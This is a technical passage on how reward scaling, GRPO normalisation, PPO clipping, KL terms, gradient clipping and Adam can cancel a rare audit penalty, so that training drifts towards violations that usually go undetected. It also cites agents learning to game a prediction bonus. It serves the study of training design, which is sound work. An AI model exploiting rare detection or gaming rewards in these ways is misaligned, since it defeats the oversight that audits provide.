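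### Squashed and categorical value targets

Another approach compresses large values with a fixed function and trains the critic on the result. Symlog replaces x with sign(x) ln(1 + |x|), which turns −999.8 into −6.9 and barely changes 0.2. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) compared several ways of normalising value learning, including a "signed hyperbolic" function that behaves like a square root for large values. Both functions can be inverted, so compressing a single target loses no information about M.

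A critic that minimises squared error on compressed targets learns the mean of the compressed values, which differs from the compressed mean. For a violation in the one-choice example, the average symlog target is 0.999 × 0.182 − 0.001 × 6.91 = 0.175, which converts back to +0.19. The square-root version gives about +0.13, whereas the correct value is −0.8. This error does not bias the policy gradient if the critic serves only as a baseline. If the critic's predictions are used in place of a penalty that arrives later in the episode, violating appears better than complying, and more data will not correct the error.

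Categorical targets avoid this error. The critic divides the range of possible values into bins and predicts a probability for each, and the trainer computes the value as the probability-weighted average of the bins. The loss depends on the probabilities, so a target of −1000 produces a step of about the same size as any other surprising target. With a probability of 1/1000 on the lowest bin, the average is correctly −0.8. But the network has to learn that small probability fairly accurately, because an estimate below 1/5000 gives the violation a positive value.

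### How GRPO cancels the size of the penalty

GRPO has no critic to protect. It samples G answers to a prompt and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Let one answer score D less than the others, which all score the same. The mean is then D/G below the common score, and the standard deviation is D√(G − 1)/G. After the division, the low answer has an advantage of −√(G − 1) and each of the others has 1/√(G − 1). D has cancelled. With eight answers the figures are −2.65 and +0.38, whether the penalty was 1 or a million. (Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the variance. The formulas in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) then give −2.47 for the low answer.)

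Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) show in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no advantage in any group can exceed √(G − 1) in size, and that as one reward goes to minus infinity, the advantages approach the values above even if the other rewards are unequal. The differences among the remaining answers' advantages vanish because the trainer divides their reward differences by a very large standard deviation.

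If four answers in a group of eight contain the violation, the chance that all four go undetected is 0.999⁴, or 99.6%. Each violating answer then gets a reward of 0.2 and an advantage of +1, while each compliant answer gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1. In the remaining 0.4% of groups, one violating answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven answers, including three violating ones, get +0.38. The table compares the resulting push on θ with two alternatives.

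| Treatment of the group's rewards | Push, no penalty (99.6% of groups) | Push, one penalty (0.4%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract mean, divide by group's standard deviation (GRPO) | +0.5 | −0.19 | +0.5 |
| Subtract mean only | +0.05 | −62 | −0.2 |
| Subtract mean, divide by long-run standard deviation, 22.4 | +0.002 | −2.8 | −0.009 |

GRPO pushes towards violation by about 0.5 per answer, when the true gradient is −0.2, away from it. Letting the number of violators vary from group to group, as it would in practice, reduces the push only to about 0.46. The estimate is much less noisy than REINFORCE's, so a training curve would look healthy.

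Raising M cannot fix the sign of the average push, because M has already cancelled. Lowering the gain cannot fix it either, because g cancels in the groups without a penalty, where a reward of 0.0002 for violating gives the same advantage of +1 as a reward of 0.2. Only more frequent detection helps. For a very large M and four violators in eight, the average push becomes negative when q reaches about 1/4. With two answers per group, one of them a violation, q must exceed 1/2, because normalising a pair preserves only the sign of the difference between its rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) observes. Training then favours the violation if it gets the higher reward of the pair more often than the lower.

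A large enough group fixes the problem. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that GRPO's average update approaches the true policy gradient, up to a positive factor, as the group grows. In this example, the group must be large enough that it rarely lacks a penalty, which by the same arithmetic requires a little over 8,000 answers to one prompt.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, describes the same cancellation with a small bonus in place of a large penalty. The experiments trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text game and added a reward, weighted by a coefficient λ, for correctly predicting the next observation. Many groups contained only failed attempts. In such a group, attempt i earns

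Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ − pᵢ,

where C is the shared score for failing, sᵢ is the prediction bonus before weighting, and pᵢ is a small penalty for invalid actions. If the λsᵢ vary much more than the pᵢ do, normalisation gives

Aᵢ → (sᵢ − s̄)/σₛ,

with s̄ and σₛ the mean and standard deviation of the bonus. This does not contain λ. The proof is one line of substitution, and it holds only while the bonus dominates the group's spread.

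A sweep over λ was consistent with this. With λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7, 9 and 7, and all three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less. The agents had learned to stay in predictable situations, where their forecasts were correct, instead of completing the task. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of training without the bonus. The paper is a single-author preprint, but Wang registered the experiments in advance. A penalty M is also a coefficient, so in a group where it dominates the rewards, normalisation cancels M in the same way.

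### Dropping the division

An easy modification is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) classifies three popular methods by how they treat the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update. DAPO discards groups in which all answers score the same, but that would not help here, because the rewards vary in a group with four unpenalised violators, so it would not be discarded.

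Without the division, the average push in the table is exactly −0.2, but the advantages are back on the raw reward scale. The penalised violator has an advantage of −875 and the other seven answers have about +125 each. One group in 250 pushes θ by −62 and the rest push it by +0.05. The trainer needs to average about 390 such groups, or about 3,100 answers as before, to make the noise as small as the signal. The penalised batch could again drive the policy to an extreme in one step, unless a later stage of the pipeline shrinks the update.

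Dividing by a standard deviation measured over a long history, as in the last row of the table, is a possible compromise. It keeps the sign and shrinks the penalised violator's advantage to −39. However, the history must contain several penalties, which is hard to guarantee once violations become rare. The current batch is not enough, since 88% of batches of 256 contain no penalty.

### Normalising each reward separately

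A designer who combines several rewards might prefer to normalise each one before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose this in *GDPO* for models trained on, say, both correctness and format. They object that GRPO discards differences in the size of the total reward. GRPO gives two answers the same advantages, ±0.71, whether they score 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though a 2 means that the better answer has met both requirements. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, multiplies it by its weight, adds the results, and then normalises the sum over the whole batch.

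In the one-choice example, the method would treat the gain from violating and the penalty as separate rewards. The gain contributes a push of +0.5 in every group. The penalty contributes −0.19 in 0.4% of groups and nothing in the rest, where it is equal for all eight answers and so has no spread. Its average contribution is −0.00076 times its weight. M cancels again, but the weight does not, because it is applied after the normalisation. A weight above about 660 would turn the average push towards compliance.

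The final normalisation undoes this. With a weight of 1,000 and 32 groups per batch, a batch without penalties keeps its push of +0.5. In a batch with one penalty, the weighted advantages raise the standard deviation to about 177, which reduces the batch's push from −5.4 to −0.03. The average over all batches is about +0.44, so the learner still drifts towards violation. Liu and colleagues found that leaving out this step occasionally made training fail to converge, so removing it is risky.

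They also report that weighting the rewards often fails to set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than another, and they recommend giving the easier reward only when the answer does well enough on the harder one. With a random audit, this would withhold the 0.2 from violators who are caught, and the average gain from a violation would fall from 0.2 to 0.1998.

### Experiments with and without normalisation

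Most tests of GRPO's normalisation use rewards between 0 and 1, or slightly outside that range, and no rare penalties, and their results are mixed. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best theoretical case for it. The paper shows that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the variance of a prompt's rewards limits how sharply the objective curves, so dividing by the standard deviation gives larger steps on prompts where large steps are safe. On mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned better with GRPO's normalisation than with none or with one divisor for all prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three methods were not statistically distinguishable.

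Their proof divides an exact gradient by the true standard deviation, which is positive and so cannot change the gradient's direction. In the one-choice example, this would give −0.009, as in the last row of the table. GRPO goes wrong because it estimates the standard deviation from eight answers, and the estimate is small whenever they contain no penalty and huge when they do. As a result, it gives full weight to the misleading groups without a penalty and much less to the informative groups with one.

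Dropping the division has also caused problems. In a tool-calling task with rewards for correctness and format, Liu and colleagues found that GRPO without the division improved correctness as much as standard GRPO but never learned the format. Two other papers favour dropping it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that the division gives scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 much the same advantages as scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and in one diagnostic run its model improved faster without it. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left the division out because it amplifies noise when rewards are graded.

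The 2026 work on robust policy optimisation that supplied the bound of √(G − 1) was motivated by a different kind of noise. Its method treats an extreme reward as a scoring error, limits its influence, and restores the differences among the other answers. Accuracy improved in all 20 of its mathematics comparisons. The method would be counterproductive for a deliberate penalty, because the difference it restores among answers that escaped the penalty is the extra 0.2 that violators earn over compliers.

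*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, contains the nearest thing to a test with rare penalties. It uses scoring rules that give the highest average score for reporting one's true probability, such as the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 99% likely but claims 99.99% can expect to gain 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose an extra 4.6 in the other. The incentive to be honest therefore depends on an occasional loss about 460 times the usual gain. In the one-choice example, the ratio is higher, at 5,000.

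The experiments compared training with and without division by the group's standard deviation, under the logarithmic rule and a milder quadratic one. With the division, both scores steadily worsened during training. The forecasts were about as accurate as without it in picking the most likely outcome, but the stated probabilities were too extreme. The same happened under the quadratic rule, whose losses are bounded, so the shrinking of large penalties cannot be the whole explanation.

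## Probability-ratio clipping and KL regularisation

A penalty that is still large after reward scaling enters PPO's objective as a large negative advantage. Probability-ratio clipping then removes most of the effect of the penalty's size, while KL regularisation preserves most of it.

### The clipped objective for a penalised action

PPO collects a batch of episodes and makes several updates from it before collecting the next. Call this a round. Let w be an action's current probability divided by its probability when the batch was collected, so that w = 1 at the start of each round. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of

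min( wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where A is the advantage and the clip function moves any w outside the range to the nearest limit. They suggest ε = 0.2. For a negative advantage, the expression simplifies to

A · max(w, 1 − ε).

For an action with a negative advantage A, the gradient of the clipped objective is wA∇log π while the probability ratio w is above 1 − ε, and zero below that. With ε = 0.2, once the action's probability has fallen by 20%, lowering it further doesn't improve the objective in that round, however large the penalty.

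Suppose the learner with one choice collects a batch of 256 episodes. Half are violations, and one of those violations incurs the penalty of 1,000. With the batch average as the baseline, the penalised violation has an advantage of about −996, each of the other 127 violations has +4.0, and each compliant episode has +3.8. If the updates are small, v falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and stops, because below 0.4 the penalised episode contributes no gradient and the 127 unpenalised violations push v back up. Given enough small updates, a penalty of 30 would have the same effect in this round as one of 1,000, because any penalty above 25.6 outweighs the gains from the batch's 128 violations.

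At this rate, an action's probability falls a hundredfold after 21 penalised rounds, since 0.8²¹ is just under 0.01. Penalties become rarer as v falls, so a learner starting from v = 0.5 would need about 860,000 episodes to incur 21 of them, even if nothing raised v in between.

But the rounds without a penalty raise v. At v = 0.5 there are about seven of them for each penalised round, so violations become more common over time if each raises v by more than about 3%. At v = 0.05 there are about 78, and an increase of more than 0.3% per round is enough. The clip allows increases of up to 20%. It therefore cuts the rare large correction but can leave the frequent small increases untouched, which reverses the direction of training much as GRPO's normalisation does.

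For a language model, PPO and GRPO usually compute a separate ratio for each token (a word or part of one). An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can fall much faster than any one token's. If 21 tokens each become 20% less likely in a single round, that exact answer becomes about a hundred times less likely. However, harmless tokens in the answer also become less likely, and the model can still produce the same violation in different words.

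Removing the clip would be risky. Schulman and colleagues tested their method on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The method averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty.

### Where the clip fails to hold

Clipping does not limit the first update of a round, because the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient at w = 1. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this update can move the policy arbitrarily far. For the learner with one choice, the clip boundary at v = 0.4 corresponds to θ = −0.405. A penalised batch of 256 episodes gives a gradient of about −1.9, so any step size above about 0.21 overshoots the boundary. If the trainer updates on one episode at a time, a step size above 0.0008 is enough to overshoot. The earlier fall in v from 50% to 0.7% at η =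 0.01 was an overshoot of this kind. The size of the penalty therefore still affects the first update, unless a later stage of the pipeline shrinks it.

Later updates can also push a ratio past the clipping boundary. Clipping removes the clipped sample's own gradient, but gradients from other samples change the same network weights and may push the ratio further, as may momentum from earlier updates. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that the combined gradient met the condition for pushing a clipped ratio further out in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. With ε = 0.2, ratios above 4 occurred on almost all of their tasks. They proposed a "rollback" that reverses the incentive once the ratio leaves the clipping range, which would keep the change a penalty causes in an action's probability closer to the 20% limit.

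Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, measured ratios from 0.007 to 4.48 on a simulated four-legged robot, even though ε was only 0.1. These are extremes, but a ratio of 0.007 means that an action's probability fell 140-fold in one round. The figure of 21 rounds therefore describes the clip's intended effect, and an actual run may suppress an action much faster. Their alternative drops the clip and ends the round once the average of |w − 1| passes a threshold. This gives rare actions little protection, because cutting an action's probability from 0.005 to zero changes the average by only 0.01.

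The clip also has no effect on a penalised action whose probability has risen. When the advantage A is negative and the probability ratio w is above 1, the objective is wA, which has no lower bound, and the gradient grows with w. This happens mostly when the data come from an older policy. If a violation had probability 0.005 when the learner committed it, but 0.05 by the time the trainer processes the episode, then w = 10 and the penalty is multiplied by ten.

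Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem while training an agent for the video game *Honor of Kings* on a system that pooled episodes from many versions of the policy. Their dual-clip PPO adds a second limit for negative advantages:

max( min( wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ), cA ), with c > 1.

*Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) had put a similar upper limit on the ratio to stop large values from destabilising training. When the ratio w exceeds the limit c, the gradient is zero. With c = 3, a violation that has become ten times as likely since the episode was sampled gets no correction from that episode's penalty. This is tolerable when penalised episodes are common, because newer ones will follow. When only one violation in a thousand incurs a penalty,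 the trainer may be discarding the only penalised episode it will get for a long time.

*Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (Markowitz and Staley, 2023) uses a milder fix, replacing the ratio in the objective with the logarithm of the action's probability. The gradient before clipping is then A∇log π, without the factor w, so an action that has become ten times as likely is pushed down with normal strength, not ten times as hard. Actions that have already become less likely get a slightly larger push than in PPO. The change improved results on simulated robots, but the experiments did not involve rare penalties.

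### The optimum under a KL charge

A trainer with a KL charge maximises

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π log(π/π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training, and β sets the weight of the charge. To find the best policy, add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition that probabilities sum to 1 and set the derivative for each action to zero:

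r − β log(π/π_ref) − β − λ = 0.

Solving for π gives

π = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

In the one-choice example, where a violation earns −0.8 on average, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of a violation by exp(−8), or about 0.0003. If the reference policy violates in half of episodes, the optimal policy violates in about one in 3,000. Doubling M to 2,000 changes the factor to exp(−18), or about one in 66 million. If the trainer first clips rewards at −10, a violation earns +0.19 on average. The factor is then exp(1.9), or about 6.7, and violations rise from 50% to 87% of episodes.

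A smaller β makes the result more extreme in either direction. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a language model to write database queries, starts with β at 0.005 and lowers it in steps to 0. At 0.005, the best policy in the example almost never violates with the full penalty but almost always violates with the clipped one. A KL term this weak would not correct the incentive if earlier stages of the trainer had reversed it.

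The r in the formula must be the average over audits, because the policy chooses whether to violate but does not control whether it is audited. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) relates the KL optimum to fine-tuning on answers weighted by reward. If a trainer weighted individual episodes by exp(r/β) instead, an unpenalised violation would have a weight of exp(2), or about 7.4, and a penalised one a weight of almost zero. Because penalties are rare, the average weight would still be about 7.4, and violations would become more common. A larger penalty would not prevent this, because a weight cannot fall below zero.

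### What it costs to remove a rare behaviour

A KL term discourages large changes to the policy, but it does not cap the effect of a penalty on a rare behaviour, because removing that behaviour is a small change. Suppose the reference policy shows the behaviour with probability v. Removing it with the least divergence means setting its probability to zero and dividing all the others by 1 − v. Every remaining answer then has log(π/π_ref) = −log(1 − v), so the divergence is also −log(1 − v), which is roughly v for small v.

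| Reference probability of the behaviour | Charge for never doing it, β = 0.1 | Charge for always doing it, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.69 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 1.4 |

The last column shows that the KL penalty does prevent the new policy from switching to very rare behaviour. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) notes that this form of the divergence becomes very large when the new policy favours something the reference policy almost never does. The KL penalty for dropping a one-in-a-thousand behaviour is almost 7,000 times smaller than the penalty for adopting it all the time.

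An identity in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) leads to the same conclusion. It rewrites the objective as β log Z minus β times the divergence from the best policy, so the maximum is β log Z. In the one-choice example, Z = (1 − v) + v exp(r/β), where v is the reference probability of a violation and r is the average reward for one. As the penalty grows without limit, Z falls to 1 − v and the maximum falls to β log(1 − v), or −0.069 for v = 0.5. With an average reward of −0.8, the maximum is already within 0.0001 of that limit. A more severe penalty therefore barely changes the maximum, because avoiding violations adds only a small KL term.

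The KL penalty keeps the probability above zero because its slope grows as the probability falls, but the growth is only logarithmic. Cutting the probability v from 0.5 to 0.005 produces an opposing slope of 0.53, still less than an expected loss of 0.8.

The KL term has more influence on how far a penalty's effects spread to the harmless steps of an episode. With β = 0.1, reducing a harmless habit from 90% of answers to 10% raises the KL term by about 0.18, far more than removing the rare violation does, so at the optimum the term favours a narrow correction. It doesn't protect useful but rare behaviour in this way. If a penalised argument also contained an unusual but valid line of reasoning, the policy could lose both with almost no increase in the KL term.

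KL regularisation can also limit how fast the policy responds, if the reference is the policy from the previous round. The best policy for each round then multiplies an action's odds by another exp(r/β), so several rounds can move the policy well past where a fixed reference would hold it. Schulman and colleagues tested a KL term of this kind that doubles its coefficient β after a round whose divergence is more than 1.5 times its target. The doubling takes effect only in the next round, after a rare penalty has already moved the policy. The KL term also does not restrain the first update of each round, because its gradient is zero where the two policies are the same. Its best average score was 0.74, a little below that of clipping.

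In GRPO, the KL term can resemble a cap on the penalty because it is separate from the rewards, as in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and so is not divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with four unpenalised violations, the standard deviation is 0.1, so a β of 0.1 is equivalent to 0.01 in the original units of reward. If one of the eight incurs the penalty, the standard deviation is about 331 and the same β is equivalent to 33. The KL term therefore counts over 3,000 times more heavily against the penalty than against the gain from violating.

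### Asymmetric clips and policy drift in language models

Many language-model trainers now use a wider upper clip than lower clip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.28 and 0.2 as typical values for DAPO, which introduced the practice. The wider upper limit is meant to let the probability of rare good answers grow quickly, and *ReToolSQL* uses asymmetric limits for that reason. When audits are rare, however, training cannot distinguish an unpenalised violation from a good answer. If every round moved the probability ratio to its clipping limit, penalties would have to occur in 45% of rounds to stop violations becoming more common under symmetric limits of 0.2, and in 53% with the wider upper limit.

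*BandPO* (2026) argues that even the wider limit holds back improbable actions, because the permitted rise is proportional to the old probability. An action with probability 0.001 can reach only 0.00128 in one round. This is useful when the improbable action is a violation that training has suppressed. For its probability to rise a hundredfold takes at least 26 rounds with an upper limit of 0.2 and 19 with 0.28, if no step overshoots. A method that relaxes the limit for all improbable actions would also let the violation return faster.

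The lower clip also affects entropy, the variety in a model's choices. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on mathematics questions with rewards decided by coin flips. Entropy fell under symmetric limits of 0.2, even though the rewards carried no information. Tightening the lower clip raised entropy, because it stops the trainer from pushing improbable choices down further. With real rewards and no upper clip, a lower limit of 0.15 kept entropy steady. The paper recommends such adjustments to preserve exploration and reports that they did not reduce average accuracy. However, a tighter lower limit makes a deterrent slower to take effect. Cutting a violation's probability a hundredfold takes 29 penalised rounds at 0.15, compared with 21 at 0.2, and some of the variety preserved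 may consist of violations.

*CPGD* (Liu, Meng et al., 2025) provides the most direct comparison of clips and drift terms. It reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science questions that included images, with no penalty for diverging from the original model. GRPO and two similar methods collapsed partway through training. *CPGD* attributes the collapse to large probability ratios on answers with negative advantages, a gap in PPO's clipping that dual-clip PPO closes. Adding a dual clip at 3.0 stabilised GRPO, and so did a policy-drift term, which penalises the divergence KL(π_old‖π) between the policy that collected the batch and the current one. *CPGD* warns that the dual clip can make learning from negative advantages ineffective because it zeroes the gradient so often. The drift term still supplies a gradient outside the clip range, which pulls the ratio back.

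The drift term reverses the order of the two policies in the divergence, so the penalty becomes infinite if training removes a behaviour completely. In practice, it too does little to preserve rare behaviour, because making a one-in-a-thousand behaviour a hundred times rarer gives a divergence of only 0.0036.

In experiments by Liu, Meng and colleagues, the clip mattered even though only about 1% of ratios reached it. When they removed both the ratio and the clip from the objective, training was stable, but the answers shrank to trivial outputs that earned the reward for correct formatting. The experiments used ordinary rewards for correctness and format, so they show how useful these restraints are but not how they affect a severe penalty.

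Two recent designs restrict negative updates further. *ASymPO* (2026) includes a floor on each token's probability, below which a negative advantage has no effect. This limits the total suppression of a token, whereas PPO's clip limits it only within each round. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open model, describes discarding answers with negative advantages if the policy has moved too far since it produced them. It reports that this improved stability in some settings, and argues that a model learns most from its own current mistakes. If only one episode in 2,000 incurs a penalty, the discarded answer could easily be the only penalised one.

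## Gradient-norm clipping and Adam

Gradient-norm clipping and the Adam optimiser are the last two stages, after the clipped objective. Both make training steadier, and each removes most of what is left of the penalty's size.

### Clipping by global norm

The global norm ‖h‖ of a gradient h is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, taken over all weights at once. With a limit of c, the trainer replaces h with

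h · min(1, c/‖h‖).

Gradient-norm clipping keeps the gradient's direction and limits its length to at most c. Standard PPO code uses c = 0.5. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) lists a limit of 1.0 for pre-training both GPT-3 and Llama 2.

For the learner with one choice at v = 0.5, trained on batches of 256 episodes with no baseline, a batch without a penalty has a gradient of about +0.05, which clipping leaves unchanged. A batch with one penalty has a gradient of −1.9, which clipping shrinks to −0.5. Any penalty above about 280 gives the same −0.5. Since 88% of batches contain no penalty, the average update is about −0.016, while the true gradient is −0.2. The average update still points towards compliance, but it is less than a tenth the size of the true gradient.

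As the policy improves, the average clipped gradient also changes sign. At v = 0.05 it is about +0.003, towards violation. The pushes in the two directions balance near v = 0.33, so this learner would keep violating in about a third of its episodes, and increasing M would not change that. Raising the clipping limit c above about 0.78 would make the average point towards compliance at every v, although with c = 1 and a small v it keeps only about 7% of its true size.

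Clipping a penalised batch also shrinks the parts of its gradient that are unrelated to the penalty. Suppose a second weight, which affects only the ordinary task, has a gradient of 0.1 in every batch. Clipping reduces this to 0.026 in a penalised batch. If the trainer updates after every episode, a penalised episode's gradient is about 500 long, and the second weight gets a thousandth of its usual update. This has little effect overall, because penalised batches are rare. A different effect may matter more in large networks, where ordinary gradients can already be longer than c. When they are, clipping gives every batch's gradient the same length, so a penalised batch counts for no more than any other.

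Larger batches reduce the problem, because clipping comes after averaging. With 4,096 episodes at v = 0.5, a batch must contain at least five penalties to exceed 0.5, which happens in about 6% of batches.

### What is known about the bias

*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) shows that when the trainer computes exact gradients, clipping affects only the early speed of training, which still converges to the right point. When the gradients come from samples, clipping introduces an unavoidable bias, because the average of clipped gradients differs in length and direction from the clipped average. For some kinds of noise, training settles a distance of σ from the right point, where σ is the gradient's standard deviation. The lower bounds on this error apply to any clipping limit up to 2σ. For the one-choice learner with batches of 256, 2σ is about 1.4, so limits of 0.5 and 1.0 are both covered.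 These are worst cases, though, and with a limit of 1 the one-choice learner would still move toward compliance.

*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which clipping removes a rare signal completely. With probability ω, a sample's loss is (x + r)²/2, and otherwise it is x²/2, so the expected loss is lowest at x = −rω. Gradients are clipped at a quantile of their size, a common way to set the limit automatically. If that quantile is 1 − ω and x starts at zero or above, clipping always shrinks the rare gradient, x + r, to the common gradient, x. Training then settles at x = 0, the best value for the common samples alone. With ω = 1/1000, raising r from a thousand to a million moves the true optimum from −1 to −1,000, but the trained value stays at 0.

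*Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) proves that the average clipped gradient still points downhill on the loss if the noise is bounded and the clipping limit is large enough relative to it. The noise from a rare penalty is bounded, but the bound grows with M. Keeping this guarantee therefore requires raising the clipping limit along with the penalty, which defeats much of the purpose of clipping.

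### Adam's response to a single penalty

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average s of their squares. When a new gradient h arrives, it computes

m ← b1 m + (1 − b1)h, s ← b2 s + (1 − b2)h²,

and moves the parameter by η m/(√s + δ), where η is the learning rate and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The usual decay rates are b1 = 0.9 and b2 = 0.999. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters only early in training.

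Suppose the gradient has been zero for a long time and a single spike of size H arrives. Then m = 0.1H and √s = 0.032H, so the parameter moves by 3.2 times the learning rate. H has cancelled. On later steps m shrinks by a factor of 0.9 and √s by very little, so the parameter keeps moving in the same direction by smaller and smaller amounts. The total is

η (1 − b1) / [√(1 − b2) (1 − b1/√b2)],

or about 32 times the learning rate. The table gives the movement in units of η, with b1 = 0.9. Its last column assumes an ordinary gradient of 1 and a spike of 1,000, and counts the steps until the spike contributes no more to s than the ordinary gradients do.

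| b2 | Movement on the first step | Total movement | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3.2 | 32 | about 6,900 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 10 | about 920 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 6 | about 210 |

The last row matters for language models because Heilman and Mohanty report b2 = 0.95 for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and b2 = 0.999, a single penalty of any size lowers θ by about 0.01 and reduces v from 0.5 to 0.498. Under plain REINFORCE with η = 0.01, one penalised episode lowered θ by 5.

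The size of the penalty does have one effect, which is to slow other learning. Just after a thousandfold spike, ordinary gradients move the parameter at about 1/32 of their normal speed. Over the whole recovery, the learner loses about 5,600 steps' worth of ordinary progress. Each further tenfold increase in the spike adds about 4,600 steps to the recovery. During that time, the gain from violating changes the policy more slowly, which is useful, but all other learning that depends on the same parameter slows too.

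### When common gradients outweigh rare ones

Suppose a parameter has a gradient of 1 in one direction at every step, and a gradient of 100,000 in the other direction once every 10,000 steps. The rare gradient is ten times stronger on average, so the parameter should move in its direction. Each spike moves the parameter by 32 times the learning rate, but it also raises s, Adam's running average of squared gradients, to about 10 million. This shrinks the ordinary steps to 1/3,000 of the learning rate. Because s then decays by 0.1% per step, it falls to about 450 after 10,000 steps, and the ordinary steps grow to 1/21 of the learning rate. Over the full cycle, the ordinary steps add up to 93 times the learning rate, so Adam moves the parameter the wrong way by about 61 times the learning rate.

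What matters is how the interval between spikes, K, compares with W = 1/(1 − b2), the number of steps over which Adam averages squared gradients. If the spikes are stronger by a factor of ρ on average, then the movement due to ordinary gradients, divided by the movement due to spikes, is roughly

(2W/ρK) e^(K/2W),

as long as K is at least a few times W and s has not fully recovered between spikes. With ρ = 10 this exceeds 1 once the spikes are a little over seven times W apart. That assumes even spacing. Random audits leave some long gaps by chance, and ordinary steps grow exponentially in a long gap, so the reversal begins when the average interval is only between two and three times W.

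When spikes come more often than that, Adam gets the direction right. If the same tenfold advantage comes from spikes of 10,000 once in 1,000 steps, Adam with b2 = 0.999 moves about 25 units the right way and 3 the wrong way. With b2 = 0.95, W is only 20 steps, and Adam moves about 6 units the right way and 726 the wrong way.

As the one-choice learner learns to comply, v falls and penalties become rarer, so Adam can start to push the policy towards violation. With batches of 256 and v = 0.005, about one batch in 780 contains a penalty. Adam with b2 = 0.999 still moves the policy towards compliance. With b2 = 0.95, it moves the policy about 6 units towards compliance and about 400 towards violation between one penalty and the next. At v = 0.0005, penalties are about 7,800 batches apart, and b2 = 0.999 also fails.

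### The Reddi counterexample and AMSGrad

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gave the first proof that this can happen. The paper starts from the observation that, in practice, large and informative gradients occur only rarely and their influence dies out quickly. In its simplest example, an optimiser chooses x between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx on every third step, with C > 2, and −x on the other two. The losses over three steps add up to (C − 2)x, so the best choice is −1. With b1 = 0 and b2 = 1/(1 + C²), Adam ends up at +1, the worst choice. The gradient of C raises √s to nearly C, so x moves only about one unit toward −1. By the next step s has fallen to about 2, and the two ordinary steps together move x more than one unit back toward +1.

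That value of b2 is far below anything used in practice. But Reddi and colleagues also prove that for any fixed decay rates with b1 < √b2, which includes all the usual settings, there is a problem on which Adam fails, even when the large gradients arrive at random. In a simulation with b1 = 0.9 and b2 = 0.99, the slope was 1,010 once in 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to +1. The rare gradient outweighed the others combined by only 1%, so this is a less severe test than the tenfold reversal above.

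AMSGrad modifies Adam to divide by the square root of the largest s seen so far, so the effective step size never grows back. In the tenfold example, ordinary gradients then move the parameter by about 3 units per cycle and the spike moves it by 32, which restores the correct ratio. However, one penalty permanently slows all later learning that depends on that parameter, by a factor of about 3,000 in this case. AMSGrad also has no effect until the first spike. If 10,000 ordinary steps come first, they move the parameter 10,000 units the wrong way, and at a net 28 units per cycle it would take about 350 spikes to undo that.

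Reddi and colleagues found that AMSGrad did better than Adam in small image-classification tests. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found an error in the original convergence proof and gave a new proof. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) shows that AMSGrad can settle at a local maximum of the loss on a simple problem with several peaks and valleys. Heilman and Mohanty say that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad.

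### Proofs that Adam converges

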